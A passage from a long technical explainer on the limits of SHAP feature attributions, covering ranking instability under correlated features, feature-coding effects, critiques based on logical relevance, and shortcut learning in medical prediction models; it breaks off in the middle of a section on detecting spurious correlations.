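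The experiment's 49.5% figure is weaker support for the proof than it appears. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the results by how LightGBM and XGBoost choose among duplicates when they build trees. That explanation only makes sense if the researchers retrained the models with the copies included. The original features may then have lost credit because the new models used them less, which would also lower their interventional SHAP values. The experiment does show that adding redundant columns can greatly change a feature's apparent importance without changing accuracy.

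### How coding changes a feature's importance

How analysts represent a feature also affects its attribution. They often group a continuous feature such as age into ranges. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a score for each year of age, and the average age is 42. A 22-year-old gets an interventional SHAP value of 0.01 × (22 − 42) = −0.20 for age. If an analyst groups everyone under 50 and represents them all by a typical age of 35, the value shrinks to −0.07, because 35 is closer to the average than 22 is.

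*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a lender that wants to hide how much its model relies on age. The experiments used US census data and XGBoost models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then kept the model fixed, grouped age into 12 ranges of equal width, and replaced each person's age with the median for their range. The SHAP value of age fell to 0.37, and age became the fifth most important feature.

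In other tests, they trained a new model for each way of grouping age. Age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people, and it often fell by three to five places where age had been the top feature. These larger effects are less troubling than they sound, because a model given only someone's age range has less information about age, so a lower SHAP value may correctly describe the new model.

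The tests with a fixed model are better evidence that coding alone can mislead. Hwang and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible. The ranges it found usually hid age better than ranges of equal width did. However, a model that receives a typical age instead of the real one may change its prediction. With only two age ranges, 88.6% of the explanations in the income data still added up to the original decision, compared with 94.6% for seven ranges. Merging racial categories hid race even more effectively. In the insurance data, putting Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and about 98% of explanations still matched the original decision. An auditor who received only the merged data could easily conclude that the model ignored race.

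The way categories are coded can also produce odd attributions when nobody is trying to hide anything. Many models need categories as separate yes/no columns, a format called one-hot encoding. A medical model might have one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". Hwang and colleagues note that an explanation could give a large value to "smoker = no" and a small value to "non-smoker = yes", although both mean that the patient doesn't smoke. To address this, they add up the SHAP values of all the columns that come from one feature.

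### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Retraining the same kind of model on the same features can change which of two correlated features looks more important. Suppose an outcome depends equally on X₁ and X₂. A model that outputs X₁ and one that outputs X₂ are then equally accurate, and small chance differences in training may determine which one an analyst gets. For the person with both features equal to 2, interventional SHAP gives X₁ and X₂ values of 2 and 0 under the first model, and 0 and 2 under the second. Conditional SHAP also reverses the ranking, but the values only change from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1.

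*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how gradient boosting, the method that XGBoost and LightGBM use, can come to rely on one of two nearly interchangeable features. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. A small difference in the random sample of training data can determine which of the two features the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the signal the features share. According to the paper, what remains slightly favours the feature already in use, so later trees tend to choose it again.

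Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five features that had equal influence on the outcome and a correlation of 0.9. In a single model, credit became steadily more concentrated on one feature as the number of trees grew. When they averaged the SHAP values of several independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration did not increase. A single model with about 15,000 trees produced the least reproducible rankings of any approach they tried, so using a bigger model does not solve the problem.

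Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ridge regression shrinks weights without dropping features, which makes the division of credit among correlated features less arbitrary. A random forest trains its trees independently, so in theory the trees' chance choices between correlated features largely cancel out within one model.

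Retraining sometimes changes attributions less than SHAP's own sampling does. In a study of repeated SHAP runs, Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining a model and drawing a new background sample for SHAP. Retraining generally had the larger effect on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, while background sampling had the larger effect on two datasets with about 45,000 people each. This makes sense because retraining on a larger dataset tends to produce more similar models.

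### The impossibility proof

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of features cannot always have three desirable properties at once.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
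- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. The paper calls this the Rashomon property, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features above the other, say X₁ above X₂. Because it is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But in some model X₂ is more important, so a faithful ranking must put X₂ above X₁ there. This is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists.

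A computer proof checker verified the argument, so its conclusion holds whenever its assumption does. The proof's steps do not use correlation. The paper argues that the assumption holds when swapping the features would not affect how well a model can predict, and when training treats them alike and involves some randomness. In practice, this means that the features must be similarly important as well as correlated.

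The paper's experiments show that correlated features can swap ranks often or hardly at all, depending on how much their importance differs. In a dataset on breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order was nearly random across 50 models, with a flip rate of 48%. Two other features in that dataset had a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and their flip rate was only 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, a person's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. The paper's subtitle, which says that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete "under collinearity", is therefore too broad.

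It is less clear how much two features' effects on the outcome must differ to avoid reversals. For a correlation of 0.9, one simulation in the paper suggests they must differ by nearly a factor of two, but a more detailed simulation produced no reversals once the effects were 1.1 and 0.9.

Reversals in feature ranking also require randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models had identical rankings. A lender that keeps using one model will not see its feature ranking reverse for this reason, but the ranking may reverse when the lender updates the model or an auditor trains a copy.

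The theorem concerns a feature's importance averaged over many people, while a refused applicant cares about a single prediction. The paper argues informally that individual explanations are at least as unstable, and supports this with a simulation of 10,000 loan applications. In the simulation, 25 models were trained on data that included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model was used.

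### How common are reversals?

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate of more than 10%. A dataset therefore qualified if three of the 20 models disagreed with the others about one pair. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable (95% confidence interval: 56% to 77%).

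A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair of its features is unstable, so the figure is not the share of feature rankings that are unreliable. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and 93% of those with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter, and reversing them would make little difference to readers of the explanation.

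The paper calls 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models are often too few to detect a pair with a flip rate just above 10%. But checking many pairs could also inflate the figure, since some fairly stable pairs may cross the threshold by chance. The datasets came mostly from a collection for testing machine-learning methods, and companies that remove redundant features before training may have fewer problems. Across three different model settings tested on eight of the datasets, 50% to 75% of them were unstable. Such reversals are common, but the survey doesn't show how often they affect the top-ranked features.

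### Averaging over models

The proof does not rule out a stable ranking that allows ties. Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. If half of the models output X₁ and the other half X₂, the person with both features equal to 2 gets an average of 1 for each. An analyst can then report that the two features are equally important, instead of choosing one by accident.

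Averages of real models are almost never exactly equal, so the paper counts two features as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much that average would vary by chance.

In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, the flip rate for similar features was 16% to 19% with a single model and 3% to 4% after averaging 25 models. Recalculating SHAP on different data samples with the same model made no difference, because the disagreement was between models.

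The researchers' full method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), varies the models' settings and selects models that use different features. This may not be worth the effort. In the first-mover experiments, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining with different random seeds gave almost the same stability as DASH on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9. On the breast tumour data, DASH scored 0.925 for stability, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.376 for the usual approach of explaining the single best model.

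Some pairs need many more models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, averaging 25 models still left a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports that the rate fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so there was probably just one set of 50 to average. Their formula suggests this pair needs about 120 models to lower the flip rate to 5%.

An average of SHAP values over many models describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which is useful to a scientist looking for important predictors. But if a bank uses the model that outputs X₁, the average still gives X₂ half of the credit, although X₂ had no effect on the bank's decision. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused them needs that model's own SHAP values. For people examining a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values next to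 the average, with a warning about any rankings that retraining could reverse.

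## Can SHAP credit a feature that makes no difference to the prediction?

Exact SHAP values can also mislead when the features are independent of each other. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that SHAP can give more credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction than to one that determines it. In their examples, the model uses the irrelevant feature for some people, but its value could not have mattered for the person in question. Such features differ from suppressors, which do change a model's output, and from features that the model never reads.

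The argument relies on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set; otherwise it is irrelevant.

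Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy or an income below $20,000, and considers age only for the remaining applicants. For someone with both a recent bankruptcy and a low income, either feature is enough to guarantee refusal, so each is a minimal sufficient set by itself. Both are relevant to the refusal and age is irrelevant, although age could be relevant for an applicant with a higher income and no recent bankruptcy.

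### The counterexample

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) examine a three-feature classifier that can be read as predicting how many extracurricular activities a college student takes up.

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, urban home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honours, non-urban home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |
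| Not honours, non-urban home | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model predicts 1 for every honours student and for nobody else. The prediction to explain is for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, so it is 1. The only minimal sufficient set therefore contains just honours status, and home and field of study are irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues treat all 12 combinations as equally likely. This makes the features independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values. The average output is 17/12 when nothing is known, 5/3 when only the urban home is known, and 1/2 when the field is known, whether or not the home is also known. It is 1 whenever honours status is known. Each row below shows how much the average changes when a feature is added to those already known.

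| Already known | Weight | Honours | Urban home | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1 − 17/12 = −5/12 | 5/3 − 17/12 = +1/4 | 1/2 − 17/12 = −11/12 |
| Honours | 1/6 | | 0 | 0 |
| Urban home | 1/6 | 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 | | 1/2 − 5/3 = −7/6 |
| Sciences | 1/6 | 1 − 1/2 = +1/2 | 0 | |
| Both other features | 1/3 | 1 − 1/2 = +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **SHAP value** | | **0** | **+0.083** | **−0.5** |

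The only feature that determines the prediction gets zero credit, and both irrelevant features get some. The model predicts 1 for the student in every field, but someone reading these values might think that she would take up more activities in another field.

Honours gets zero credit because two effects cancel out. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities if her field is still unknown, because she might otherwise have been one of the very active arts students. Once her field is known to be sciences, the same information raises the expected number, because the model predicts 0 for science students without honours.

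The values therefore depend on predictions for quite different students. If the 7 and the 4 in the table were both 2, honours would get +0.33, home 0 and field −0.17, even though the model's predictions for honours students would be the same.

The exact zero also depends on assuming that all combinations are equally common. If arts students made up a sixth of the college instead of a third, honours would get +0.25 and field −0.25. Field, which is irrelevant, would still get as much credit in absolute terms as the feature that determines the prediction.

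### Regression and smooth models

One objection to this example is that it averages class labels, which makes little sense if the labels are only category names. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) respond with a regression model, whose outputs are ordinary numbers. The model has two on-off features and a constant α, which can be any nonzero number.

| First feature | Second feature | Output | Output if α = 0.25 |
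|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a person with both features equal to 1, the second feature is irrelevant because the first guarantees an output of 1. The average output is 1 − α when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1 + α when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. A feature's SHAP value is the average of two changes in this output, one when the feature becomes known before the other and one when it becomes known after. For the first feature, the changes are +α and −α, so its SHAP value is 0. For the second, they are +2α and 0, so its value is α. Increasing α can therefore make the irrelevant feature's credit arbitrarily large.

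*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to Lipschitz-continuous models, in which a small change in the inputs can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. In its example, both features range from 0 to 2, and the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If both features are 1 and α is 0.25, the SHAP values are again 0 and 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues add that the problem can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

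The smooth example is less convincing than the table, because the second feature is irrelevant only if the first is exactly 1. If the first is 0.9, raising the second from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow an analyst to treat nearby values as equal, and few real measurements are precise enough to rule this out. If the analyst counts anything from 0.9 to 1.1 as a 1 and ignores output changes of up to 0.2, the second feature becomes relevant.

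### The replacement value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames these results on v, the function that assigns a value to each set of known features, and not on the Shapley formula. The main replacement is

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used a similar function in 1954 to measure voting power, where a coalition counts as 1 if it has enough votes to win. With the new function, a feature gets credit in a given order only if adding it makes the known features sufficient. Its Shapley value is the share of orders in which this happens. In the college example, honours gets 1 and the other features get 0, whatever the model predicts for arts students. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

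The new values leave out information that people often want from SHAP. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against a prediction. They also add up to 1, not to the difference between the score and the baseline.

They also work poorly for confidence scores, because someone has to decide how large a change in the score matters. Suppose a score is 0.9 times one on-off feature plus 0.1 times another, and both are 1. If changes of 0.05 or more matter, only the two features together are sufficient, so each gets 0.5. If only changes above 0.15 matter, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. If each feature is on half the time, ordinary SHAP gives 0.45 and 0.05, which describes this model better than either result.

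The logical definition covers every conceivable input, including impossible ones, so it depends on the model's behaviour where it had no data, just as interventional SHAP does. The two hospital models in the earlier example predicted the same for every real patient but differed on toddlers weighing 80 kg. For a real toddler, age is relevant under model A, because being a toddler guarantees a score of 0.10, but irrelevant under model B, because an 80 kg toddler would score 0.90.

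Checking sufficiency over all inputs is also too slow for complex models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, a program that checks only a sample of cases. It counts a set of features as sufficient if no case in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. This is fast and works for any model, but they acknowledge the result may not fully reflect the model if the sample is poor. For example, if only one person in the sample earns exactly $41,317, that income counts as sufficient for the prediction unless the analyst groups similar incomes.

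*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) points out that the Shapley formula is one of many indices of voting power and that it is unclear which would suit explanations best.

### Are the two measures answering the same question?

SHAP averages over many alternative inputs, while relevance concerns what guarantees one particular prediction. A feature can change the average without affecting the guarantee.

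*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. The tree predicted the disease for one patient who had no petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin that are a well-known warning sign. The absence of petechiae got a SHAP value of −0.143, larger in magnitude than the +0.045 for the absence of vomiting, even though petechiae were irrelevant to this prediction and vomiting was relevant.

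Huang and Marques-Silva count this as misleading, but a doctor would probably find the −0.143 sensible. The absence of a warning sign is evidence against the disease, and here other features outweighed it. If a feature always pushes the output in the same direction, a value that counts against the prediction can never belong to a minimal sufficient set, which the logical definition requires for relevance. Any other value would only have strengthened the prediction, so the guarantee holds without fixing that feature. The feature is irrelevant under that definition, but this doesn't mean that the model gave it no weight.

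Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that SHAP and relevance may measure different things. They reply that they cannot think of any meaning of importance under which such SHAP values would not mislead people. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed an earlier version of the method and wrote that any effect of the features on the output "will be reflected in the generated contributions". Honours affects the output but gets a SHAP value of zero, which is a fair counterexample to that claim.

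But Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values more narrowly, as the change in the expected prediction when one conditions on a feature. Under that definition, a zero means that a feature's effects average out, not that it has none. The Shapley conditions guarantee zero credit for a feature that never changes v, but home and field do change v in the college example, so the calculation is consistent with those conditions. The counterexamples refute a common reading, that the features with the largest SHAP values determined the prediction.

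In print, other researchers have mostly proposed alternatives or pointed to SHAP's record rather than disputing the calculations. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value to avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence by He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have pointed out limitations but say that SHAP has proved effective and contributed to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This is true, but a method can be useful for finding predictive features across a whole dataset and still be a poor guide to what guaranteed one prediction.

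### How often does this happen?

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked every possible classifier with four binary features and a binary output, except the two that always give the same answer. There are 65,534 such classifiers with 16 possible inputs each, or just over a million cases.

| Result | Classifiers with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
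| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero SHAP value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all, ignoring signs | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The paper reports the percentage of classifiers affected, which makes the problem look more common than the percentage of cases does. In about nine out of ten cases where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, it outranks only relevant features with the opposite sign. Many of these cases may resemble the meningitis case, where SHAP reports evidence against the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. That is a good reason not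 to suggest altering the feature to change the outcome, but a weaker reason to leave it out of an account of the evidence.

Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables that training would be unlikely to produce. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva note that listing every function is not feasible beyond a few features, so they turned to published decision trees. In the meningitis tree, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7%). In a textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases (about 17%). They also built decision diagrams, a compact relative of decision trees, from five public datasets, where the rates ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

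These rates are high enough to show that the problem isn't confined to invented examples. But they cover all possible combinations of feature values in the two trees (768 and 486), so a combination of symptoms that doctors never see counts as much as a common one. The SHAP calculations also treated all combinations as equally likely, whereas analysts usually calculate SHAP values from real reference data. Huang and Marques-Silva mention that early tests with a single baseline case instead of an average gave even higher rates for on-off classifiers, but they do not report the figures.

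Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP with nuSHAP on ordinary trained models, including boosted trees and a neural network for images of handwritten digits. They scored how well the two programs agreed on each prediction's top five features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same features in the same order. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small iris dataset, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data, and close to 0 for the digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, even though agreement was good on some of the smaller datasets.

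The comparison also cannot show how often SHAP misleads people, because it uses nuSHAP as the standard and nuSHAP measures something different. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. One counterexample does refute the claim that SHAP never ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. How often this happens for real cases in large trained models is still unknown, partly because exact SHAP values for complex models are usually too slow to compute.

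## Does the mismatch show a faulty model or a gap in expert knowledge?

An expert may find a faithful attribution unreasonable either because the model relies on a shortcut or because the expert has misjudged the people in the data. In a well-known case, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The records did show this pattern, because patients with asthma had received more intensive care, but doctors correctly believed that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

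### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

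The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death described past patients correctly, but it was dangerous for deciding whom to admit. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's pneumonia patients have asthma and that all of them go to intensive care, where 5% die. Without intensive care, 20% would die. Among the other patients, 11% die, so the overall death rate is 10.4%. A model whose only feature is asthma will predict a risk of 0.05 for patients who have it, and the SHAP value of asthma will be 0.05 − 0.104 = −0.054. The prediction is calibrated and the attribution is faithful to the model, even though patients with asthma would be at higher risk than the others without intensive care.

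If the hospital then started sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 0.06, the death rate among asthma patients would rise from 5% to 20%. A model trained on the new records would give asthma a SHAP value of +0.081. The sign would change because the treatment had changed, even though the disease had not. Testing the original model on more patients from the old records would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had also received intensive care.

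The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also do well because they are treated aggressively. A network might then recommend against admitting them.

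Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a transparent model on data from 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every part of it. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The researchers didn't use SHAP, but a less transparent model trained on the same records would probably give asthma a negative SHAP value.

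The transparent model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Because this is only a guess, they recommend investigating it before changing the model.

Such a model can be hard to correct even after someone finds the implausible feature. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. In the invented hospital, deleting it would raise asthma patients' predicted risk to 0.104, only about half their risk without intensive care. No one can estimate the right figure from the records, because every asthma patient in them received intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma column might not help either, because a correlated feature such as wheezing could take its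 place.

### When doctors order a test

Some features that seem unrelated to a patient's health are informative about it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict who would still be alive three years later. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared the information in the test result with the information in the timing of the order, meaning the hour, the day of the week and, where possible, the time since the patient's previous test of the same type.

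A test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests for which at least one kind of information improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The effect can be large, as it is for white blood cell counts.

| When the doctor ordered the count | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
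| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. The timing of a test therefore reflects the doctor's judgement of the patient, which may not appear anywhere else in the record.

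The hour of a test is a good predictor, so a blood specialist who called its large SHAP value absurd would be wrong about its use for prediction. Other evidence supports the explanation. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied a sample of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that those in poor health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

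Caruana and colleagues describe a similar surprise in a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A small number of recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, as one might expect if sicker patients make more visits, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week, so they were already getting regular care.

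Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models with one type of test at a time, so the 68% doesn't measure how much timing would add to a model that also included a patient's diagnoses and drugs. Some of the effect may be biological, since levels of certain substances in the body vary over the day. The timing of a test does not itself affect survival and, as they point out, no doctor would delay a test to improve a patient's chances.

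The pattern also depends on each hospital's schedule for collecting blood. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that staff routinely collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the medical team's rounds. If a hospital moved this collection to 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer suggest that staff were worried about the patient, and a model trained at another hospital would rate many stable patients as high-risk. The hour of the test can therefore be sound evidence in one hospital and a shortcut in another.

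Even where the pattern holds, the model's predictions may add nothing to what doctors already think. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* describes models trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic and administrative data, such as charges for what doctors ordered on the first day. They predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results for models that use full medical records. A high score from such a model may largely reflect the concern that led doctors to order the tests.

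Researchers now treat bias from testing patterns as a known problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) includes among its sources of bias the more frequent testing of sicker patients and tests ordered because a clinician suspects a problem. It also measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions.

### Diet from knee X-rays

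Image models provide the clearest evidence that machine learning readily finds shortcuts. Researchers at the US hospital network Dartmouth Health trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used more than 25,000 images. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. These scores are modest, but the researchers say chance alone does not explain them.

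A knee X-ray contains traces of the equipment and clinic that produced it. If diets differed between centres, these traces would help a model predict who drinks beer, even though the knee itself does not show this. The researchers tried to remove such traces, with little success. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* quotes one of them, Brandon Hill, as saying that a model prevented from learning one such element will learn another that it had previously ignored.

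The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, but the researchers caution that a model's ability to detect something does not prove that the model uses it for another task. The study therefore doesn't establish exactly how the networks predicted diet.

A radiologist would be right that a knee's anatomy doesn't show whether someone eats beans, but wrong to conclude that knee images couldn't predict diet. The mismatch here is good evidence of a shortcut, because it is hard to think of any way that eating beans could change a knee. With asthma and pneumonia, however, the doctors could think of a reason for the pattern once they considered how hospitals treat such patients.

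*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists documented examples of shortcuts, including models that detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can do well on a test set full of treated patients and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

Testing a model at another hospital does not always reveal a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from separate collections, so a model could succeed by telling the collections apart. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the outside data may contain the same shortcut, in which case the model will pass the test.

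More recent work suggests that shortcuts are still common in medical image models. *RoentMod* (2026) used software to add signs of one disease to chest X-rays that originally showed none. Existing models then raised their estimates for other diseases as well. The models may have learned this link because the diseases occur together in real patients, but co-occurrence is a poor reason to diagnose a second disease from signs of the first.

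### Asking clinicians to rate a model's rules

If experts can recognise patterns that will not hold elsewhere, their disagreements with a model should help improve it. Expert-augmented machine learning tests this idea. A program first turns a set of decision trees into simple rules, each defining a group of patients. Clinicians read a description of each group and judge whether its members are more or less likely than average to have the outcome. The researchers then rank the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the outcomes in the training data, and reduce the influence of rules whose two ranks differ most.

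In the first study of the method, published in 2020, 15 clinicians rated 126 rules for predicting deaths among intensive-care patients. According to *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, their ratings helped uncover hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that distort an association, as intensive care did for asthma. Using the ratings improved predictions for patients from a separate sample, but not for test patients from the original data.

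Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the method to predict whether children on ventilators would be successfully off them 12 hours later. The data covered 1,436 periods on a ventilator at two intensive care units, and 25 clinicians rated 46 rules. The ratings mostly agreed with the data, explaining about two thirds of the variation in the rules' success rates.

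To identify the most serious disagreements, Digitale and colleagues divided the difference in ranks by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, which gives more weight to cases where the clinicians agreed with each other. One rule that stood out by this measure described children who had typically been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data came off the ventilator successfully in the next 12 hours, so the rule ranked lowest of the 46. The clinicians' ratings placed it 43rd from the bottom, among the most promising.

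New data better supported the clinicians' view. The success rate for this group was 20% among test patients from the same unit and 40% at the other unit. The zero success rate in the training data was evidently peculiar to those patients, and a model that relied on it would have underestimated success elsewhere.

Another disputed rule described children with low consciousness scores and slightly lower airway pressure than average. The clinicians ranked it 4th from the bottom, but it ranked 30th in the training data. The ranks alone don't show whether the clinicians underestimated these children, perhaps because sedation can lower the score, or whether the rule reflects something peculiar to that unit.

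| Patients | AUC of the original model | AUC with clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients from the same unit | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| Patients from the other unit | 0.791 | 0.799 |

One would expect this result if the clinicians had mainly objected to local peculiarities, which help a model at the unit where it was trained and hurt it elsewhere. But the gain at the other unit was small (0.007 before rounding, 95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), and the decline at the original unit was not statistically significant. The table also shows the best of several versions of the adjusted model, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Because both units belong to the same health system and use the same brand of record software, the study provides little evidence about very different hospitals.

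Clinicians' objections therefore seem to help predict which patterns will fail, though not well enough to justify deleting every rule they dislike. Researchers still have clinicians review machine-learned rules, as in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026), for instance, which describes the development of a warning system for intensive care.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

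Experts can object to a shortcut only if the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that users do not already suspect. Their experiments used only images and covered four attribution methods related to the saliency map, including integrated gradients but not SHAP.

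The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added the same signal to images that it had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal.

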